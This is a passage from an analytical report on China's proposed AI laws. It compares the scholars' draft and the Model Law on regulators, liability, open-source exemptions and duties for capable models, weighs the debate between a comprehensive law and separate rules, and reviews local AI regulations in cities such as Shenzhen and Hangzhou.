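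A new office would need engineers who can test advanced models, and it would still have to consult the health ministry about hospitals and the financial regulators about banks. The National AI Office would most help companies whose products, such as general chatbots, do not belong to any one sector.

Without a single regulator, agencies could reduce repeated work by accepting each other's tests. Article 64 of the scholars' draft would promote "mutual recognition" of safety assessments and build a national testing platform with shared standards and test data. If the industry ministry had checked a model for dangerous behaviour, for example, the CAC could accept the result and test only the model's political content.

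Because the article only "promotes" this and does not require any agency to accept another's result, a cautious official could keep asking for a new one. Cheng reported that companies found it hard to tell where tests of large models ended and ethics reviews began, yet both drafts leave ethics review to other rules (Article 40 of the Model Law and Article 42 of the scholars' draft). Ministries have since required companies to include proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

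### Who pays for harm

Under the scholars' draft, compensation depends on the type of AI. If an ordinary AI product harms someone, the provider pays only if it failed to meet its duties under the law (Article 85). If the product is critical AI, the provider must pay unless it proves it was not at fault. The Model Law applies this burden of proof more widely, to any developer or provider that neglected its duties and infringed someone's personal rights (Article 66).

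Article 90 of the scholars' draft assigns responsibility when one company builds on another's foundation model. If a clinic's software supplier builds an app on such a model and breaks the law, the supplier is responsible. The model's provider shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, about the illegal activity and did nothing. Cheng argued that existing rules put too much of the burden on the company that offers the service, which often has little control over the underlying model. But Article 90 also places most of the burden on that company. The article helps small suppliers mainly by requiring a contract that sets out who handles which risks.

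Both drafts keep fault as the general basis for compensation. If a careful company's AI agent enters a stranger's server and copies a price list, the stranger would probably receive nothing from the company under either draft. But the scholars' draft preserves ordinary product liability in Article 88, which may help people injured by a defective robot or car. It also encourages companies to buy insurance, and Article 91 would let victims claim directly from the insurer.

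Article 87 of the scholars' draft has a "safe harbour" that protects a company from liability for its users' copyright violations if it responds properly to complaints. An artist could ask an image service to block a prompt or close an account. A service that failed to act in time would share responsibility for the additional harm. The article would turn factors that courts already consider into a clearer procedure, though a service would still be liable if it should have noticed a violation without a complaint.

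Both drafts would give regulators much stronger penalties than the current ministry rules do. The maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or a share of annual revenue, 4% in the Model Law and 5% in the scholars' draft. Companies with effective compliance systems could receive lighter penalties, in some cases even for crimes.

### Exemptions for open-source and small developers

Article 95 of the scholars' draft excludes "free and open-source AI" from the entire law, along with scientific research and personal use. Han Xuzhi's reason for excluding open-source AI was that people who publish a model for free cannot control what others do with it, and that extra duties could damage a community that much of China's AI industry depends on.

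The reason justifies a narrower exemption than the draft's, because a developer can still test its model before publishing it. Under Article 95, a company could release one of the country's most capable models for free without the safety assessment that a small paid app would need. The drafters may not have intended this, because Article 90 has its own exception for open-source foundation models, which would be unnecessary if the law did not apply to them. Version 2.0 of the Model Law has a narrower exemption, under which free open-source providers could reduce or avoid liability only under certain conditions.

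The research exemption has a similar gap. Han would exclude research that does not lead to a product or service, mainly to spare university laboratories. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it to write its own software is not doing pure research, but it may not be providing a product to anyone either.

The scholars' draft would do less for small companies than Cheng's essay suggests. She argued that treating every company alike would favour large ones, and called for simpler filing and cheaper testing for small firms. The draft promises them access to public data and computing, but would not exempt them from the risk assessment in Article 42. Version 2.0's user threshold would help them more directly, and version 3.0 adds tax incentives. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft is also meant to ease the burden on small firms.

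A user threshold could exempt harmful products, though, such as an app that gives dangerous medical advice to 500 users. It would be safer to excuse small companies from paperwork only when their products carry little risk.

### Duties for the most capable models

Article 43 of the Model Law would make developers of foundation models set up an independent body of mostly outside members to supervise development. Developers would also have to publish a yearly report on their social responsibility and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. Outside supervisors could notice problems that employees have reasons to ignore. But the article gives them no power to stop a training run, and it does not require tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks.

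The scholars' draft requires an assessment of critical AI at least once a year, an emergency plan and a named person responsible for safety. Regulators could also carry out random tests. Article 77 adds duties for "general AI", including "value alignment", which means training a system to act in line with human values. Developers of general AI would have to assess safety regularly and report the results.

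The draft defines what its English translation calls "AGI" as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" that is useful in many fields. That covers much more than the future system with roughly human abilities that the term suggests, and a good chatbot already qualifies. Article 77 could therefore apply to dozens of companies from the day the law took effect, unless regulators set a stricter standard.

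### A public chatbot under the scholars' draft

The invented company in Chengdu, with its own model and 640,000 users, shows what the scholars' draft would change.

| Stage | Now | Under the scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training on novels | No copyright exception clearly applies | Allowed if the use passes the test in Article 24 |
| Before launch | The CAC tests the model and decides whether to accept the filing | The company assesses the risks itself or hires an assessor (42) |
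| After launch | Algorithm filing within 10 working days | Registration if regulators classify the chatbot as critical (53) |
| Labels | Visible and hidden | The same, now in a law (48) |
| Sending chat logs to Singapore | Data-export rules | No change |
| Harm to a user | The user generally has to show fault | The company has to disprove fault if the chatbot is critical (85) |
| Skipping a safety assessment | Low fines, unless another law applies | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of revenue in serious cases (82) |

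The company might still have to go through the CAC's test before launch. Article 53 preserves other registration duties required by "laws and regulations", but in Chinese legal usage this phrase normally excludes ministry rules, which are the source of the current filing system. The CAC would probably argue that its rules should continue, or ask the State Council to move them into a regulation. If the CAC succeeded, the company would have to do both the new assessment and the old filing.

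The company would next need to know whether its chatbot was critical AI. An ordinary question-and-answer service might not be, but a mode that acts as a friend to lonely users might qualify because it could have a major effect on them. Once regulators notified the company, it would have seven working days to register and they would have 30 to respond. It would also have to create a safety department, publish contact details for the person in charge and tell users about any risks it found.

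A user seriously affected by the chatbot could ask for an explanation and have a human take part in a new decision. If the company ignored a request, the user could sue under Article 40. The novelist whose book the company used for training would lose her strongest argument, that no exception covers such use, but she could look for her publisher among the sources the company would have to mark.

### How much influence the drafts have had

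Some of the drafters are well placed to influence officials. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters of version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation. The Zhejiang team consulted ministries and worked on its draft while doing research for two local regulations in Hangzhou. But no official is known to have adopted any of the three drafts, or to have promised a negative list or a National AI Office.

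The evidence is clearer that the scholars borrowed from the government. Article 14 of the Model Law repeats, almost word for word, most of the list of banned content in the 2023 measures on generative AI. The scholars' draft takes its standards for training data from the same measures, and its maximum fine matches the one in the Personal Information Protection Law.

A few later official texts resemble the scholars' draft. The draft proposed visible and hidden labels in March 2024, and the CAC's labelling rules required both from September 2025. Six months after the draft proposed registering large foundation models, a standards committee recommended registering AI systems above a computing threshold. Neither similarity is good evidence that the draft influenced the later texts, since China already required labels on deepfakes and the EU had already chosen a computing threshold for its law.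 The scholars also proposed an answer to the copyright question about training, but two and a half years later the Supreme People's Court left that question open.

China's privacy law suggests that experts' drafts may have little influence on the final AI law. A CASS team working at a government office's request finished a draft privacy law in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. DigiChina notes that little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021, because technology and the law had changed so much. AI is changing faster. The scholars' draft AI law is less than three years old, and it has an article on social media bots but none on agents that can spend a user's money or log in to another company's server.

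## Whether to pass one law now or keep adding separate rules

AI's rapid change is also the main argument against passing a comprehensive law soon, because a law that takes years to write may fit the technology badly by the time it passes. Officials have not chosen between the two approaches. In November the NDRC promised both a general law and better separate rules, Caixin reported. Scholars and deputies therefore disagree mostly about which should come first and how much the general law should contain.

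### The case for a law

On 17 June 2025 the NPC Standing Committee announced a motion from deputies for an AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) lists state funding and favourable financial policies among the motion's aims. These deputies wanted a law to help AI companies as well as control them. But a promise of support is worth little unless the law requires someone to provide the money, and the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law does not.

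Other participants in the 2025 session wanted narrower changes. Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, proposed a separate statute on AI face-swapping and voice imitation. It would limit their use, improve the rules of evidence and increase criminal penalties, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, 2025). In China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025), a deputy head of the China Writers Association called for copyright standards for AI.

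The legislature's leadership was cautious. MLex (2025) took its promise of further research that March as a sign of doubt about a comprehensive law, at a time when industry wanted growth and China was competing with the US. After the Cybersecurity Law was amended in October, Werner (2025), in *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, wrote that China had moved AI regulation into its cybersecurity framework instead. The State Council's May 2026 plan overtook that conclusion. Industry insiders said the plan showed that China now had enough practical experience, according to Phoebe Zhang's *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future of technology?*

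Many legal scholars also want a law. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, find five faults in the current system: unclear goals, an incomplete structure, uncertainty about who regulates, inflexible methods and gaps in jurisdiction. Experts and local lawmakers told the state news magazine Liaowang (*AI立法地方探路*, 2026) that only national legislation could settle citizens' rights, problems that cross regional borders and responsibility for AI. Some suggested that a law should first state that AI is not a legal person, so a human or company must answer for it, and then divide responsibility among its providers, deployers and users.

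These arguments are strongest on large fines and no-fault compensation, and weaker on duplicated paperwork. Even some supporters of a comprehensive law are in no great hurry. Li Shiliang, an NPC deputy who heads Sichuan's lawyers' association, told Procuratorate Daily that one was necessary "in the long run" and that work on it should advance steadily.

### The case for separate rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made the fullest case for waiting in an interview with Legal Daily in July 2026. Zhi gave three reasons:

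- China has experience with "small, fast and flexible" rules (小快灵), which have dealt with real problems.
- AI's uses differ so much between industries that separate rules can be more precise. A law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles.
- Court cases, local laws and experimental legislation can supply examples for a later national law.

An AI system that reads X-rays needs to be tested on patients' scans, while one that sets couriers' routes needs limits on how fast couriers must work. A single legal article covering both might require little more than that AI be safe and fair.

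Zhi supports passing a unified law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi doesn't say how to tell when they have been met, so opponents of a law could argue for delay every year on the grounds that the technology is still changing.

Zhi's own priorities for the next three to five years are close to what supporters of a law want. They include a higher rank for the filing rules, clearer responsibilities, and rules on data ownership. Zhi considers the lack of rules on data, algorithms and computing the industry's greatest legal obstacle. But a true property right in data would probably need a law, so separate ministry rules could not achieve all of these priorities.

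Separate laws can also contain empty principles. Zhi cites the new AI provisions in the amended Cybersecurity Law as a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI, but they impose no duties on developers.

### Proposals in between

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that an AI law should focus on two frameworks. An "issue framework" would guide or require the whole industry to consider important social values and interests. A "governance framework" would set out who decides each kind of matter and by what procedure.

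For AI companions, the issue framework might list emotional dependence and children's welfare as concerns. The governance framework might let the CAC set safety tests, require it to consult health officials, and give companies a way to challenge its decisions. These examples are illustrative, since Dai did not describe specific clauses. Such a law could be short and still have practical effects. It would leave the hardest judgments, such as how much dependence is too much, to the agencies it named.

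Dai also thinks China can reuse the tools it developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. That seems right for chatbots but much less so for a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

Liu Yanhong, the criminal law scholar who wants clear limits on training data, told Procuratorate Daily that a unified law does not suit the speed of AI development and that scattered rules cannot manage its risks systematically. Liu instead proposes a "coordinated" model that combines adaptability with a coherent system. Xu and Zhang propose a general law with specific rules below it, which may look much the same in practice despite the different label.

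### Speed, certainty and power

Both sides cite how fast AI is changing to support their position. Several experts mentioned the Collingridge dilemma to Procuratorate Daily, in which a new technology is easy to regulate before anyone knows its risks but hard to regulate once the risks are clear and the technology is widely used. Supporters of a law worry more about acting too late, while Zhi worries more about acting before lawmakers know what to regulate.

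The speed of AI development is a good reason to keep technical details out of a law, but a weaker reason to have no law. The right questions for testing a chatbot may change within months, so a statute should leave them to regulators. But a new model does not much change the question of who pays when an AI agent damages a stranger's server.

Companies want both certainty and room to experiment. Zhi favours tolerance for honest mistakes and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Xu and Zhang want a clear safety limit, partly so that officials do not treat every problem as a security matter and damage innovation. A developer deciding whether to license a million books needs a definite rule before training starts, while a company testing a new AI agent in a hospital may care more about permission to depart from the usual procedure.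 A general law could provide for both, but detailed duties written too early could leave little room for the hospital trial.

The choice also affects which agency gains power, though the scholars say less about this. Separate rules favour the CAC, which has written or co-written most of the main AI rules. A general law could give other agencies a larger role, or create a new regulator, as the Model Law would.

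Agencies' replies to other proposals suggest some reluctance to let the legislature rewrite the rules in their fields. Changhao Wei reports that when deputies asked for a Data Resource Law in 2025, the National Data Administration replied that existing arrangements already addressed data property rights and trading, and promised only to study whether a law was feasible. The same agency and others effectively rejected a separate law on grading cross-border data flows. They may have been right that the laws were unnecessary, but an agency that can act through its own policies also has little reason to risk losing control of the subject.

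### What cities and provinces are trying

Local legislatures have already passed AI laws or begun to consider them. The table gives their stage in mid-October 2026, mainly from Liaowang.

| Place | Stage |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Passed on 30 August 2022, in force since 1 November 2022 |
| Shanghai | Passed on 22 September 2022 |
| Guangzhou | Revised draft due for a third reading |
| Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen | At the first-reading stage |
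| Hangzhou and Guangdong province | First reading expected soon, after public comment |

The two laws from 2022 mainly promote the industry. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* has chapters on research, infrastructure, applications, support for companies and governance. It requires the government to publish lists of tasks for which it wants AI products. Shanghai's law, *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例*, is meant to build a world-class AI industry. Both cities chose advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk uses. For other uses, they rely on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards.

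Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told Liaowang that lawmakers concentrated on getting the industry started in 2022 because large models were not yet widely known. This supports Zhi's warning about legislating early, since a national law written that year would probably have included little about chatbots or agents. But Shanghai's definition of AI has lasted better than its list of priorities, because it covers computer systems that imitate or extend human intelligence, which includes both chatbots and agents.

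The 2026 drafts contain more safety rules, including safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. Many of these repeat national rules, but some go further. In fields such as healthcare and finance, Jiangsu would require AI providers to explain decisions that may affect people's rights when those people ask. National privacy law already places a similar duty on banks, for example, but Jiangsu would also place one on the banks' AI suppliers. Hangzhou would instead require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explain a system's basic principles and limits to users. A company selling the same product in both places would have to prepare for two different duties.

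### Hangzhou's draft

Hangzhou's development and reform commission, the city's economic planning agency, wrote the city's AI draft, and the public could comment on it until 27 August 2026. The main proposals below come from *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026), in the Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报.

Under one draft, Hangzhou would work with other regions to build computing facilities and share capacity, because it does not have enough. A separate draft on innovation, which city lawmakers discussed on 27 October, also provides for computing clusters outside Hangzhou and a platform to allocate capacity, according to Hangzhou Daily's *一张“网”连算力 一盘“棋”布场景* (2026). Both drafts would need other regions to cooperate, since Hangzhou cannot tell them what to build. The drafts also show that rules within one city can overlap, as China's national AI rules do.

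**Training data.** Hangzhou proposes "flexible supervision" that would moderately widen fair use of copyrighted works for training, as long as owners' lawful rights were protected. The city probably cannot make such training legal, because it has no power to add exceptions to the Copyright Law. Local officials could be more lenient, but copyright owners could still sue. The draft would also set rules for synthetic data, which is generated by software rather than collected from the world.

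The draft has what 每日商报 calls China's first separate chapter on open source in an AI law. The chapter covers developer communities, foundations, licences and compliance checks, and proposes graded safety assessments and an exemption from some liability for open-source data. The assessments could fill a gap, since nobody can recall an open model once it is released. The exemption needs clear limits, and a city cannot cancel duties that national privacy or copyright law imposes.

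Dong Yulan, who heads AI development at the commission, told Liaowang that open source still lacked clear legal rules and that local governments needed to gain experience first. This is close to Zhi's third reason for waiting. Local trials are useful for testing support for developers or new types of assessment, but less useful for copyright and compensation, where cities lack the power to try the most important changes.

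### Has anyone measured the results?

There is little public evidence that the local laws have worked. An official in Shenzhen's legislature told Liaowang that AI had clearly improved public services, city management and the work of the courts since the city's law took effect. But the legislature's check on enforcement found that officials sometimes put more effort into publishing lists of possible uses than into using AI. Liaowang gives no figures for either.

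Industry growth is not good evidence either, because cities can evidently build large AI industries without an AI law. Nanjing's AI-related industries were already worth more than 300 billion yuan when its draft law had its first reading, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *《南京市人工智能产业发展和创新应用促进条例（草案）》进入审议* (2026). Xiamen's core AI industry had passed 55 billion yuan before its law was ready, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026). Shenzhen and Shanghai also had many technology companies before 2022, so their later growth cannot show what their laws achieved.

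It is even less clear whether local laws protect people. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that local AI laws and the generative AI measures give the public little protection and mainly signal and coordinate support for the industry. The 2026 drafts include more duties than the laws she examined, but their effect will depend on penalties and enforcement.

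Experience in other sectors gives some support for testing rules locally first. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules on autonomous driving and financial AI moved from local experiments to national standards. In both fields, regulators can watch a particular use, such as a taxi service on certain roads. The same method may work less well for general-purpose models, which are not confined to one city or industry.

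One separate national rule, on labelling AI content, has a reported measurement of its effect. According to Procuratorate Daily, a survey by a university team in western China found that labelling had led to a nearly 40% increase in users' "awareness" that they should question content from unknown sources. The newspaper does not give the sample size or explain how the team measured awareness, and it notes that plenty of AI content remains unlabelled. The result is mildly encouraging for labelling but cannot show that separate rules work better than a general law.

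### What would strengthen each case

Better evidence would help more than another argument about models of legislation. The following findings would be especially useful.

| What to examine | Would favour a law soon | Would favour separate rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures by developers | Regulators find dangerous conduct but cannot impose an adequate penalty | Existing laws let them stop and punish it |
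| Harm to users and strangers | Victims lose because no rule assigns responsibility | Courts reach consistent and fair results |
| New risks | Agencies wait for each other while a risk goes unregulated | One agency adopts an effective rule within months |
| Companies' costs | Conflicting duties persist despite efforts to coordinate | Shared forms and tests remove most repeated work |
| Local laws | Companies face conflicting duties in different provinces | Local trials produce clear results that others can copy |

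Current evidence favours a short law on powers and responsibilities over a detailed code, because agencies can already write specific rules quickly. The case for acting soon would be weaker if research found that courts usually compensate victims fairly under existing law, and much stronger if evidence emerged of a dangerous internal model that no agency had the power to test.

Local governments could record compliance costs, complaints and accidents before their new laws take effect, then publish the same figures a year or two later. National lawmakers will need both sets of figures to tell which clauses worked, rather than just which ones cities liked. Zhang Linghan, who helped write the 2024 scholars' draft, told Liaowang that local laws were a way to explore approaches for national legislation and that their results were worth watching.
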